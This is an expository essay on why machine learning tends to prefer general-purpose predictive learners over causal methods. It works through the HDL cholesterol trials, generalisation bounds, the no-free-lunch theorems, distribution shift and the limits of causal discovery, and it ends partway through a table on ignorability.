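# Why machine learning prefers general-purpose algorithms to causal methods, and what domain input costs

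## The preference and the argument for it

Machine learning is the part of computer science that builds algorithms that learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Most of its well-known methods make predictions, such as a likely diagnosis from a patient's record or a label for a photograph. Causal inference, a set of methods from statistics, epidemiology, economics and computer science, deals with what would happen if somebody changed something. The two overlap a good deal, and causal methods often use learned predictions. But a causal method usually also needs someone to state which variables affect which, and computer scientists have tended to prefer methods that don't require this step. A case from cardiology, in which prediction worked but treatment did not, shows what the step is for.

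### A good predictor and a failed treatment

Doctors call HDL cholesterol "good cholesterol" because people with more of it have less heart disease. According to *High-Density Lipoprotein Function and Dysfunction in Health and Disease*, low HDL predicted later coronary disease among 2,815 men and women followed for 12 years in the Framingham Heart Study, and larger studies found the same. Drug developers then looked for ways to raise HDL. *HDL and cardiovascular disease* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports that high-dose niacin and drugs called CETP inhibitors raised it substantially but failed to reduce disease. Many of these drugs also alter other blood fats, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of HDL. Dalcetrapib comes closest to testing that effect alone, since it raises HDL by 30% and doesn't change LDL, the "bad" cholesterol. *The Role of Emerging Risk Factors in Cardiovascular Outcomes*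 reports that among 15,871 patients with a recent acute coronary syndrome, the drug did no better than placebo at preventing cardiovascular events over 2.6 years.

None of this made HDL a worse predictor. In *Position: The Causal Revolution Needs Scientific Pragmatism*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Loftus (2024) draws three graphs relating X, a person's HDL level, to Y, a score of later heart disease where higher is worse. A model could predict Y from X equally well under all three. HDL might protect the arteries, so X causes Y. Early disease might lower HDL, so Y causes X. Or a third factor, Z, might both lower HDL and raise the risk of disease. Triglycerides, another blood fat, are a candidate for Z, and *Residual risks and evolving atherosclerotic plaques* suggests that they may be "the true culprit".

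The three graphs can produce exactly the same joint distribution of X and Y. In this example, all three variables have mean 0 and variance 1, and every relation is linear with normally distributed noise. When X causes Y, Y = −0.5X + noise. When Y causes X, X = −0.5Y + noise. When Z causes both, X = −0.8Z + noise and Y = 0.625Z + noise, so the correlation between X and Y is −0.8 × 0.625 = −0.5, the same as in the other two graphs. In all three, the best prediction of Y when X = x is −0.5x, which accounts for a quarter of the variance in Y.

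If a drug sets X to a value x, we can work out the consequence by erasing the arrows that point into X, fixing X at x, and following the arrows that lead out of X.

| Graph | Best prediction of Y on seeing X = x | Average Y after setting X = x | What would lower Y, apart from acting on Y itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | −0.5x | −0.5x | Raising X |
| Y causes X | −0.5x | 0 | Nothing in the graph |
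| Z causes both | −0.5x | 0 | Lowering Z |

A drug that raises X by two units lowers the disease score by one unit under the top row and has no effect on it under the other two. The dalcetrapib trial seems to fit one of the lower rows. So do studies of inherited gene variants that raise HDL, which serve as natural experiments and which, Wang and Zhang report, have not shown a causal link with disease. But the biology is more complicated than any of the three rows. Laboratory studies keep finding that HDL particles protect blood vessels, so the amount of cholesterol they carry may be the wrong thing to raise. A better predictor is also not necessarily a better target for treatment. *Residual risks and evolving atherosclerotic plaques* notes that the link between triglycerides and heart disease weakens after adjusting for HDL, which makes HDL more useful than triglycerides for estimating risk,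 whatever its causal role.

### What the terms mean

An *intervention* sets a variable to a value from outside, as the trial did with HDL. The usual notation, do(X = x), distinguishes this from observing that X equals x. *Causal direction* is whether X causes Y or Y causes X. A *causal model* specifies which variables cause which, and so what happens when someone changes one of them. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, define the term broadly, to include any model that treats acting on a variable differently from observing it, whatever formalism it uses.

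A *general-purpose learner* is an algorithm that people apply unchanged to many tasks, with no task-specific account of how the data arise. A neural network is an example, since the same training procedure works for loan defaults and retinal scans. *Domain input is* knowledge about a particular task that a person or some other source must supply before a method can be used. For example, the claim "Heart disease does not lower HDL" is domain input, and it may be false. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, as when a hospital starts to admit older patients.

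Computer scientists also call general-purpose learners "assumption-free" or "model-free", but neither label is literally true. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) points out that standard methods typically assume that the data points are independent draws from one fixed probability distribution. This assumption is about sampling and includes no facts about hearts or loans, so it is easy to reuse across tasks.

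"Model-free" here means without a model of how the data arise. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and reward, it means that the agent learns how to act without building an explicit model of its surroundings. Such an agent constantly intervenes on the world, so we can infer little from the label about whether its data can answer causal questions.

### Loftus's argument

Loftus, a statistician at the London School of Economics, sets out six positions on why causal methods have spread slowly. In the sixth, which concerns machine learning, Loftus argues that computer science prefers general-purpose algorithms and has sensible reasons to.

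The technical argument for this preference is robustness. An algorithm that depends on a specific assumption can break down when conditions change and the assumption stops holding, a failure that a learner without the assumption avoids. For example, if an engineer builds "raising HDL protects the heart" into a treatment planner and the statement is wrong, every plan that depends on it is wrong too.

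The other reason is economic. A more automatic and scalable service has more potential customers, and a company can offer the same prediction software to a hospital and to a bank. Causal methods are harder to sell this way because they need more context for each task. Loftus gives the example of choosing the causal direction, which may take domain knowledge. Causal methods therefore seem worse on both grounds, because their extra assumptions can fail and someone must be paid to supply them. Loftus also mentions two pressures within the field, the habit of ranking algorithms by predictive accuracy on shared tasks and the temptation for referees at selective conferences to criticize any additional assumptions a causal paper makes.

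The economic argument is straightforward, but the robustness argument is less so because it covers two kinds of failure. First, an analyst may have the causal structure wrong from the start, an error that a learner avoids if it assumes no structure. Second, the world may change after training. The general-purpose learner has no obvious advantage here, because it assumes that new data come from the same distribution as the old, and a distribution shift violates that assumption. Advocates of causal models claim that their models are robust to such shifts, because a real cause should go on producing its effect when the correlations around it change. Loftus accepts that causal models can suit this problem. Both camps therefore say that their methods hold up better when conditions change, but they mean different kinds of change.

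Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018) explain more fully why causal methods are less automatic in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*. For a prediction task, experts have to choose the inputs and outputs. Given a large dataset of both, an algorithm that maps one to the other, and a metric that scores the mapping, the algorithm can then do the rest without human help, often far better than experts could. A causal question also needs an expert to describe the causal structure of the system.

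Their example is the effect of smoking in pregnancy on infant mortality. Women who smoke differ from women who don't in diet, alcohol use and access to prenatal care, and an analyst has to adjust for these differences. Birthweight is also associated with both smoking and mortality, but smoking itself lowers birthweight, and adjusting for it produces a well-known paradox: among low-birthweight babies, those whose mothers smoked die less often than those whose mothers did not. This is probably because non-smokers' babies are seldom that small unless something more dangerous is wrong. An algorithm that selects variables by their associations can make this mistake without warning, because no metric computed from observational data measures the accuracy of a causal estimate. The lack of such a metric is arguably a bigger obstacle to automation than the cost of hiring an expert.

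Experiments can sometimes replace expert knowledge. Randomly assigning a treatment lets researchers estimate its average effect without detailed causal knowledge, and web companies run such experiments routinely. Hernán and colleagues also point to games like Go, where the rules are known and a program can try out any number of moves. Lange and Kording argue that when hidden common causes confound a question, answering it takes either an expert's knowledge or a different kind of data, and that more of the same data won't help. How much of a burden domain input is therefore depends on whether anyone can run an experiment instead, which is possible for a new website button but mostly not for a rise in the minimum wage.

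### How much support the argument has

Loftus describes the sixth position as one of two that are "more speculative", cites no evidence for it, and leaves readers to judge it by their own experience. Two studies provide some indirect evidence. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and marked each sentence that presented some property as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalization in 89% and efficiency in 84%. In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) extended the question to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. They found that AI subfields such as computer vision stress performance, generalizability and novelty, whereas operating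 systems and computer architecture stress efficiency and performance. One phrase they counted as a sign of generalizability, "works in a variety of tasks", nearly defines a general-purpose learner.

This is consistent with Loftus's description but does not establish it. Neither team looked for a preference for fewer assumptions or an aversion to causal methods, and a researcher can value generalization and still think causal structure is the way to achieve it. The larger study also used word lists to detect values, a method that Birhane and colleagues had found to miss subtler expressions and favor values that are easy to spot.

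Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a later paper at the same conference, offer a rival explanation for the slow uptake. They agree that machine learning researchers are used to assumption-free methods and that expert knowledge is expensive and scarce, but they put much of the blame on testing. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, so researchers mostly test causal methods on simulated data, and practitioners distrust the results. Poinsot and colleagues found some basis for this distrust when they re-examined RealCause, a popular generator of realistic test data. They reproduced its published error of 0.17 against a true effect of 4.02, but across 100 versions of the same dataset the error averaged 0.95 and reached 9.45. If they are right, a customer who pays for an expert might still have no good way to check the results.

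Loftus argues against the preference and wants more causal modeling. Loftus also wants researchers to treat a causal model as a tool that is useful for some purpose, without first insisting that it be "correct". People usually want causal conclusions anyway, Loftus argues, citing surveys which show that health researchers slip into causal language when reporting observational studies. A researcher who uses a predictive model and leaves readers to infer the cause passes the responsibility to people who know less about the work. On this view, the additional conclusions justify the additional assumptions, and a reviewer who objects to those assumptions should first ask whether a model with fewer of them answers the question at all.

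### When a prediction is enough

Sometimes it does. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare a person who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella with a policymaker in a drought who wonders whether to pay for a rain dance. Both care about rain, but only the policymaker needs to know what causes it. Let X₀ be the decision, Y the outcome (rain) and π(X₀, Y) the payoff. Then the value of a small change in the decision is

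dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀).

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct benefit of the decision, and it depends on Y, so calculating it requires a prediction of Y. The factor ∂Y/∂X₀ is the effect of the decision on the outcome, and estimating it requires causal inference. An umbrella has no effect on rain, so ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero and a forecast is enough to decide whether to carry one. A rain dance has no direct benefit, so the decision to perform one depends on whether it causes rain.

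Their real example is hip and knee replacement, which requires months of painful recovery and is futile for a patient who dies soon afterwards. They trained a model on the insurance records of 65,395 American patients and tested it on another 32,695. Overall, 4.2% of patients died between one and twelve months after surgery, compared with about 24% of the tenth with the highest predicted risk. In their simulation, giving the riskiest tenth's operations to eligible patients at ordinary risk would avert 10,512 futile procedures a year and redirect $158 million. Setting up even this pure prediction problem took some causal thought. They left out deaths in the first month because the surgery itself might have caused some of them, and they checked that the riskiest patients showed no sign of needing the operation more.

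Identifying the patients who would benefit most from the same operation is a harder problem. *Fixing Big Data's Blind Spot* (Chipman, 2017) describes the work of the economist Susan Athey, who observes that such a model does not identify these patients. Her other example is a firm that wants to keep its customers. Off-the-shelf software can predict who is likely to leave, but the firm needs to know whom a discount would persuade to stay. At one company that studied the matter carefully, the two groups overlapped by only 50%.

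Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, express the difference as two rules for deciding who gets help. Y(1) is a person's outcome with help, and Y(0) is the outcome without it. Targeting by risk selects people for whom the expected value of Y(0), given what is known about them, passes a threshold. Targeting by effect applies the threshold to the expected value of Y(1) − Y(0) instead. The rules agree when the people at highest risk are also those whose outcomes help would change most, which is often not the case. In one American program that sent unemployed people to mandatory job services, a better model's predictions of how long each person would stay on benefits were generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

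Risk targeting still has advantages. A government may think it right to serve the worst-off first, even if that is less efficient. Effects are also much harder to estimate than risks. Without an experiment, the estimate typically relies on *ignorability*, the assumption that, among people with the same recorded variables, who received the help is unrelated to how they would have responded. A caseworker can violate this assumption by acting on an unrecorded hunch about a client. Finally, predicting need is sufficient if the help works very well for nearly everyone who needs it, as a large cash grant might for people about to lose their homes.

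A general-purpose learner can already make the predictions an umbrella decision needs, so a causal method's domain input is worth supplying only if the method stays accurate when conditions change. The learner's wide applicability and small need for domain input are of little use for a treatment decision unless someone adds an experiment or causal assumptions.

Four claims in the argument can be tested. The first is that general-purpose learners are more robust, which should show in what they can guarantee without a model of the data and in how well they perform when a rival method's assumption is false. The second is that they are cheaper at scale, which depends on what expert input has cost in practice. The third is that causal methods are more reliable under change. If so, a predictor that uses only causes should lose less accuracy when the data shift than one that uses every available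 variable. The fourth is that the domain input causal methods need is expensive, which would stop being true if data, pretrained networks or language models could supply it.

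## Theory: what a learner without a model of the data can guarantee

The statistician Leo Breiman was a well-known advocate of the robustness argument that Loftus describes. He worked as a consultant for thirteen years before joining Berkeley's statistics department in 1980. Kass (2021) recalls in *The Two Cultures* that in the 1990s Breiman saw computer scientists ignoring much of traditional statistics and often succeeding anyway. He wanted statisticians to learn from them.

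### Breiman's two cultures

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided data analysts into two cultures. Those in the first assume a formula for how the inputs produce the output, such as a linear regression, with unknown coefficients and a random noise term. They estimate the coefficients and draw conclusions from the formula. Those in the second treat the process as unknown and look for any algorithm that predicts well on cases held back from training. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture and 2% to the second.

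He objected that the first culture's conclusions describe the formula's mechanism and may be wrong about nature's. To study whether a university discriminated by sex, one statistician regressed salaries on gender and measures of academic performance such as publications. The gender coefficient was significant at the 5% level, and readers took this as strong evidence of discrimination. But the 5% figure means little unless a linear formula describes how salaries are determined, and researchers seldom checked this in such studies.

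Checking an assumed formula against the data is also hard. Breiman simulated a relation among seven variables and made it steadily less linear, and the standard tests did not reject the linear formula until the relation was extremely nonlinear. Several formulas can fit almost equally well. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five predictors out of 30, and many of the resulting regressions typically have errors within 1% of the smallest but differ in which variables appear important.

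A straight line fitted to a curved relation is a simple case. Suppose that office workers are most comfortable at 22 °C and that their discomfort, Y, grows with the square of the difference from that temperature. If X is the room's temperature minus 22 °C, in tens of degrees, then Y = X². If rooms are spread evenly from 12 °C to 32 °C, X runs from −1 to 1, and the best-fitting straight line is flat, at Y = 1/3, because hot and cold rooms are equally unpleasant. An analyst who trusted the line would report that temperature is unrelated to comfort. A flexible learner could instead divide the range into ten equal intervals and predict the average discomfort in each, without assuming the shape of the curve. With plenty of data, its mean squared error, leaving out noise, is about 0.004, compared with 0.089 for the line.

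This criticism applies less directly to causal models than to regression formulas. A causal model can specify that X causes Y and leave a flexible learner to estimate the shape of the relationship. The domain input is then the direction of causation, which Breiman's preferred test, accuracy on held-out cases, doesn't check.

### A guarantee for any distribution

The second culture has its own mathematics. In their standard textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) derive a guarantee that requires no formula for the data. It applies to a set of M predictors, fixed before anyone looks at the data, and n training cases. Each predictor has a training error, which is the share of those n cases it gets wrong, and a true error, which is the probability that it gets a new case wrong. The user wants a low true error but sees only the training error.

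For a single predictor, the n cases are like n tosses of a biased coin, where heads is a mistake. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the share of heads is likely to stray from the coin's true probability:

P(|training error − true error| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

The right-hand side depends only on n and ε, so it is the same for every coin.

A learner, however, picks the predictor with the lowest training error, which may simply have been lucky. To cover every possible choice, all M predictors must be close to their true errors at once. The probability that at least one of them strays by more than ε is no greater than the sum of the M separate probabilities, 2Me^(−2nε²). Setting this sum equal to δ and solving for ε gives the guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in the set satisfies

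|training error − true error| ≤ √( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) ).

For a million predictors, 100,000 cases and δ = 0.05, 2M/δ is 40 million and its natural logarithm is about 17.5. Dividing by 200,000 and taking the square root gives a margin of about 0.0094. If the chosen predictor gets 8% of the training cases wrong, we can be 95% confident that its true error lies between roughly 7.1% and 8.9%. A single predictor fixed in advance would have a margin of 0.0043, so searching through a million only about doubles it, because the margin depends on M only through its logarithm.

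The guarantee holds for any distribution of the data. The relation may be curved or straight, and the inputs may be causes of the target, effects of it or neither. The same calculation works for heart disease and for loan defaults, which is the best theoretical support for the claim that general-purpose learners are robust. The guarantee does not mean that the error will be small. If all million candidates were straight lines, the learner would still do badly in the office, but its training error would show this, whereas there was no such warning sign in the salary regression.

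### The assumption that remains

The derivation assumes that the data are independent draws from a single distribution. Hoeffding's inequality requires this of the training cases, and "true error" means the error on further draws from the same distribution. Breiman described independent sampling from one distribution as the one assumption in the theory of algorithmic modeling.

In a comment published with Breiman's paper, the statistician David Cox objected that people often want predictions under conditions quite different from those that produced the data. His examples were the future course of variant CJD, the human form of mad cow disease, in Britain, and the effect of an intervention, cutting the medical use of X-rays by 10%, on American cancer rates. Breiman agreed that when data are too scarce to support a prediction and a decision can't wait, it is reasonable to build a model from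 the available data, scientific common sense and subject knowledge. Pearl makes a similar point about COVID-19 in *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research* (2021). Early data were sparse and unreliable, so people had to act on prior models of how epidemics spread.

Another commentator, Bruce Hoadley, worked at the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac. He noted that a test sample is usually a random sample of the current population, so a good result on it does not guarantee a good result later. His company rebuilt some of its core products every 18 to 24 months and reduced the influence of individual inputs in case their meaning changed. Still, one of Hoadley's own scorecards, which used 27 inputs where about 15 was typical, beat one with fewer inputs on the original test sample and on samples taken one, two and three years later. So a flexible model can still perform well after the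 population changes, even though the guarantee doesn't cover that case.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what replaces the guarantee when the distribution shifts. They call the setting that supplies the training data the source and the setting where the predictor will be used the target. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on the mail of existing users and then given to a new one. Leaving out the terms for sampling error, their bound for any predictor h in the set is

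target error of h ≤ source error of h + d/2 + λ.

The term d/2 measures the distance between the domains. Two predictors in the set can disagree on different shares of the source and target cases, and d/2 is the largest difference between those two shares over all pairs of predictors. The term λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single predictor in the set can achieve, and h* is the predictor that achieves it.

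The proof has three steps. First, the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the share of target cases on which h and h* disagree. Second, by the definition of d, that share is at most the share of source cases on which they disagree plus d/2. Third, the share of source cases on which they disagree is at most the sum of their source errors. Together, these steps show that the target error of h is at most its source error plus d/2 plus λ, where λ is the sum of the source and target errors of h*.

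Suppose the filter has a source error of 3%, d/2 is 0.10 and λ is 0.04. The bound on the filter's error for the new user is then 17%. Collecting more mail from the existing users would help estimate the 3% more precisely but wouldn't reduce the other 14 points. The 17% is an upper limit, and the actual error might be much lower.

Of the two additional terms, the distance d between domains is easier to check, because unlabeled mail is enough to estimate it. Ben-David and colleagues train a classifier to tell source cases from target cases. If it can barely do better than chance, the distance is small for predictors of that kind. But λ depends on the correct labels in the target domain, which are usually missing. Two users might receive identical mail, 30% of it newsletters that one treats as spam and the other likes to read. No classifier could tell their inboxes apart, so d is zero. But a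 filter that is perfect for the first user is wrong about 30% of the second user's mail, and λ can't be below 0.30.

A more flexible learner chooses from a larger set of predictors. This can lower λ, since the set may contain one that predicts well in both domains. But it can also raise d, since there are more pairs of predictors that might disagree more often in one domain than in the other.

### No free lunch

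Even without any shift, a learner cannot do well on every task. The best-known results showing this are the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert began publishing in the 1990s. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with a person who tries to predict, on each of three mornings, whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible sequences of tasty and not tasty. A rule that always predicts "tasty" makes no errors in one sequence, one error in three sequences, two errors in three and three errors in one. A rule that predicts a repeat of the day before has the same tally, as does a rule that predicts the opposite. If all eight sequences are equally likely, every rule has an average error of one half.

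The general theorem has the same form. Averaged evenly over all possible problems, all learning algorithms do equally well on cases outside the training data. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, applies this to cross-validation, the practice of testing several algorithms on held-out data and keeping the best. He shows that "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the worst, does equally well on average over all possible problems.

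Wolpert treats the even distribution of problems as a tool for proofs. He doesn't claim that real problems follow it, and he doesn't recommend anti-cross-validation. He concludes that an algorithm's success depends on how well it is aligned with the problems people actually give it. Showing that real problems are unevenly distributed isn't enough to defend an algorithm, because an uneven distribution might favor a rival.

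Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this gives the theorem too much weight. They argue that weighting all sequences equally amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because the next label is then a coin toss whatever came before. They see no reason to accept that assumption and say it is up to Wolpert to defend it. Without it, a weaker result still holds, which is that every learner that uses only data fails on some task where another learner succeeds.

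Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a version of this. Suppose there are more than 2n possible cases and the learner sees n of them. Take 2n of the possible cases and consider every way of labeling them yes or no. At least half of these cases are unseen. For any unseen case, the labelings form pairs that differ only on that case, and the learner's answer is right for one labeling in each pair and wrong for the other. Averaged over all the labelings, its error is therefore one half on unseen cases and at least a quarter overall. On at least one labeling, then, its error is at least a quarter, although another learner that happened to favor the right answer would make no mistakes on that labeling.

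This does not contradict the distribution-free guarantee, which becomes useless if the set of predictors is too large. A set that contains every labeling of 2n cases has M = 2^(2n). The formula then gives a margin above 0.83 however large n is, so we could conclude very little from a perfect training score. For the guarantee to be useful, someone has to choose a restricted set of predictors.

### Built-in preferences

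In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) argue that a single algorithm can succeed in all interesting domains by applying the same preference for simple explanations in all of them. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David come close to the opposite view, that each task needs its own expert, when they write that every learner must use some prior knowledge about its task.

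Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, looked for this preference in real data and networks. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. Almost all randomly chosen datasets have close to the maximum complexity, but the real datasets they examined compressed well.

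One experiment used tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks. It turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column and trained an image-recognition network on these images. Such networks are designed on the assumption that neighboring pixels are related, which is meaningless for a table, but the network still performed well. Another experiment generated short strings of two symbols with an untrained version of GPT-2, an early language model. Simple, repetitive strings were exponentially more likely than complicated ones.

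A preference for simplicity also rescues the guarantee for large networks. A network with a million parameters, each stored in 64 bits, has up to 2^64,000,000 possible settings. With 100,000 cases the formula gives a margin of about 15, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The remedy is to give each predictor h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to no more than 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor then satisfies

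true error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

If simpler predictors get larger weights, a trained network that compresses to 10,000 bits might have a weight of 2^(−10,000). Its margin is then about 0.19, however many parameters it has. For the image network trained on tables, a bound of this kind nearly matched the test error Goldblum and colleagues measured.

So a general-purpose learner does have assumptions, but they are broad enough to be useful in many fields. Choosing among learners can also be largely automatic. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if someone picked the best of 100 million models by their error on 20,000 held-out cases, the chosen model's true error would, with 99% probability, be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on those cases. Task-specific knowledge can still help. Breiman himself built a decision tree to detect chlorine in chemical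 compounds from their mass spectra. It reached 95% accuracy, but only after he had studied what chlorine looks like in a spectrum and written 1,500 yes-or-no questions for the algorithm to choose from.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe many standard algorithms as taking two inputs, the data and a model that expresses the user's assumptions. The theory then guarantees that the algorithm does about as well as that model allows. On this view, general-purpose and causal methods both need assumptions from outside the data, but mistakes in those assumptions have different consequences. If a user gives a learner an unsuitable set of predictors, its error on held-out cases will be high, and the user can try another set. A user who gets a causal direction wrong may see no change in held-out error, as with the three HDL graphs. A preference for simplicity doesn't help there, because the best predictor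 was −0.5x under all three graphs.

The preference also does not address distribution shift. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish between a task that a learner cannot learn and a test case outside the training distribution, and their argument is about unlearnable tasks.

### Two senses of robustness

Loftus's robustness argument combines two properties that the theory treats separately: not depending on a guess about the form of the data, and continuing to work when the data change. The distribution-free guarantee gives general-purpose learners the first property, provided their inductive biases suit the task, but not the second.

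The overheated office shows how the two can diverge. Suppose a heat wave heats every room to between 32 °C and 42 °C. Three predictors were fitted to data from ordinary days: the straight line, the ten averages, and a curve whose designer assumed in advance that discomfort follows a square law. The square law continues to hold in one version of the heat wave, while in the other, fans switch on at 32 °C and keep discomfort at Y = 1, the level it had reached.

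| Predictor | Ordinary days | Heat wave, square law holds | Heat wave, fans switch on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.089 | 4.76 | 0.44 |
| Ten averages | 0.004 | 3.07 | 0.03 |
| Square-law curve | 0 | 0 | 2.53 |

*Mean squared error, leaving out noise and assuming plenty of training data.*

The ten averages predict well on ordinary days without guessing the curve's shape. In the heat wave they predict 0.81 for every room, the average for the hottest interval in the training data. That is far too low if discomfort keeps rising and about right if the fans hold it at 1, but the learner has no information about which will happen. The square-law curve is perfect in the first heat wave but the worst of the three in the second, the kind of failure Loftus has in mind.

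Advocates of causal models hope to do better by relying on relations that stay the same when conditions change, a property called invariance. They can prove that this works under certain assumptions. In the office example, at least one of those assumptions would have to be about the fans. The records from ordinary days are identical in both versions of the heat wave, so somebody who knows the building has to supply the information about the fans.

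## Theory: why data alone rarely settle causal direction

A record of one very hot day would have answered the question about the fans. Causal direction is harder to learn because it can remain unknown even with unlimited data from the relevant conditions.

### Two models that fit the same data

In model A, X causes Y. X is standard normal (mean 0, variance 1), and Y = 0.8X + noise, where the noise is normal with variance 0.36. In model B, Y causes X. Y is standard normal, and X = 0.8Y + noise, again with variance 0.36.

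Under model A, the variance of Y is 0.8² + 0.36 = 1, and its covariance with X is 0.8. Model B is the same with X and Y swapped, so it also gives both variables a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. Means, variances and covariance determine a joint normal distribution, so the two models produce data with the same distribution. Collecting more records would therefore give an analyst no more reason to prefer one model over the other.

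Like the HDL graphs, the models differ only in their predictions about interventions. Under A, do(X = 2) makes Y equal to 1.6 plus noise, so Y averages 1.6. Under B, do(X = 2) overrides the equation for X and does not affect Y, so Y averages 0.

*Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) shows that every linear model with normal noise has an equivalent model like this in the reverse direction. It also shows that the same problem arises for any two continuous variables X and Y. We can replace each value of Y with its percentile among cases with the same X. These percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 whatever X is, so they are independent of X. Since X and the percentile together determine Y, we can write Y as a function of X and independent noise. Swapping X and Y in these steps gives X as a function of Y and independent noise. Both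 descriptions fit perfectly, so we can't tell the direction from the data unless we restrict the function or the noise.

### Identifiable quantities

*Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) formally defines a causal quantity as *identifiable*, given a set of candidate models, if any two candidates that produce the same distribution of observed data also agree on the quantity. If the candidates are A and B, the average of Y after do(X = 2) is not identifiable, because it is 1.6 under A and 0 under B. If an engineer who knows the system rules out B, the average is identifiable and equals 1.6.

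Domain input helps by removing candidates in this way. More data of the same kind can't, because the definition already assumes the analyst knows the distribution exactly. The definition also doesn't cover estimation from small samples, so an identifiable quantity may still take more data to estimate than anyone has.

### Markov equivalence

With three or more variables, data can reveal some causal directions. The usual starting point is the Markov condition, the assumption that every variable is independent of its non-effects, given its direct causes (Lin and Zhang, 2018, *How to Tackle an Extremely Hard Learning Problem*). It implies a pattern of conditional independences for each causal graph.

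| Graph | X and Z across all cases | X and Z among cases with the same Y |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: X → Y → Z | Related | Independent |
| Reversed chain: X ← Y ← Z | Related | Independent |
| Fork: X ← Y → Z | Related | Independent |
| Collider: X → Y ← Z | Independent | Related |

Two graphs are *Markov equivalent* if they imply the same independences. The two chains and the fork are equivalent, so a test for independence can't distinguish them. For example, in a linear model, if the correlation is 0.8 between X and Y and 0.5 between Y and Z, it is 0.4 between X and Z under all three graphs.

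The collider is different. In an example from Mooij and colleagues, flat batteries and broken starter motors are unrelated across all cars, but either can stop a car from starting. A mechanic who sees only cars that won't start will find that when the battery is fine, the starter is probably broken. Together, these two facts would reveal, without an expert's help, that both arrows point toward "the car starts".

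However, an algorithm needs another assumption to infer a graph from independences. The most common is *faithfulness*, the assumption that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph, not from effects that happen to cancel. In *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) give equations that violate a close relative of this assumption and that fit a familiar medical situation. Doctors give higher doses to sicker patients, so dose = severity + noise. The drug works, so symptoms = 2 × severity − dose + noise. If severity and the two noise terms are independent, each with variance 1, the drug's effect cancels the association due to severity, and dose and symptoms have exactly zero correlation.

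If the variables are also jointly normal, zero correlation means independence. But dose and symptoms are still related among equally sick patients. An algorithm that assumes faithfulness would therefore conclude that severity is a collider, caused by both dose and symptoms. It would get two arrows backwards and miss the drug's effect.

Defenders of faithfulness reply that exact cancellation has probability zero if the coefficients are random. But with limited data a near-cancellation is just as misleading, and Kugler and colleagues point to earlier work showing that near-cancellations quickly become more common as graphs gain variables and arrows. Lin and Zhang add that infinitely many other assumptions fail just as rarely, so rarity of failure is no reason to choose faithfulness. They also note that no algorithm that assumes only the Markov condition and independent sampling can converge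 on the right class of equivalent graphs in every case.

### How the input grows

With three variables, each pair can have no arrow or an arrow in either direction, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 graphs. Two of these are loops, leaving 25 acyclic graphs. Given perfect data and faithfulness, an algorithm can narrow these down to one of 11 classes of equivalent graphs, but it can't tell which graph in the class is the true one. For example, if every pair is connected by an arrow, there are no independences to use, so all six possible orders of the variables fit the data.

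Five variables can form 29,281 directed acyclic graphs, and ten can form about 4 × 10¹⁸. With 20 variables, an expert who judges each pair separately has 190 pairs to consider. Few projects need that many judgments. An expert who can put the variables in causal order settles all 190 directions at once, and a regression of each variable on the earlier ones can then suggest which arrows exist.

The graph determines how much the data leave undecided. Kugler and colleagues find that the random graphs researchers often use in tests tend to have few equivalent graphs. But a chain of 50 variables without colliders belongs to an equivalence class of 50 graphs, because the influence could start at any of the variables.

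### Why ignorability cannot be tested

An analyst who wants the effect of a single treatment can ignore most of the graph. The direction is often obvious too, since recovery next month can't cause treatment today. But something unrecorded, like the caseworker's hunch, may influence both treatment and recovery, and analysts usually rule this out by assuming ignorability. Stith and colleagues write the assumption as Y(t) being independent of T given X, for every treatment t, where Y(t) is the outcome under t, T is the treatment received and X is the recorded variables. Treated and untreated people with the same X are then comparable, and the average difference in their outcomes is the effect.

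Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records and half of them get a drug. Of the treated, 60% recover, compared with 40% of the untreated. This difference has two possible explanations.

| | Treated patients, with the drug | Treated patients, had they gone without | Untreated patients, had they got the drug | Untreated patients, without the drug | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorability holds | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% | +20 points |
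| Doctors chose healthier patients | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 0 |

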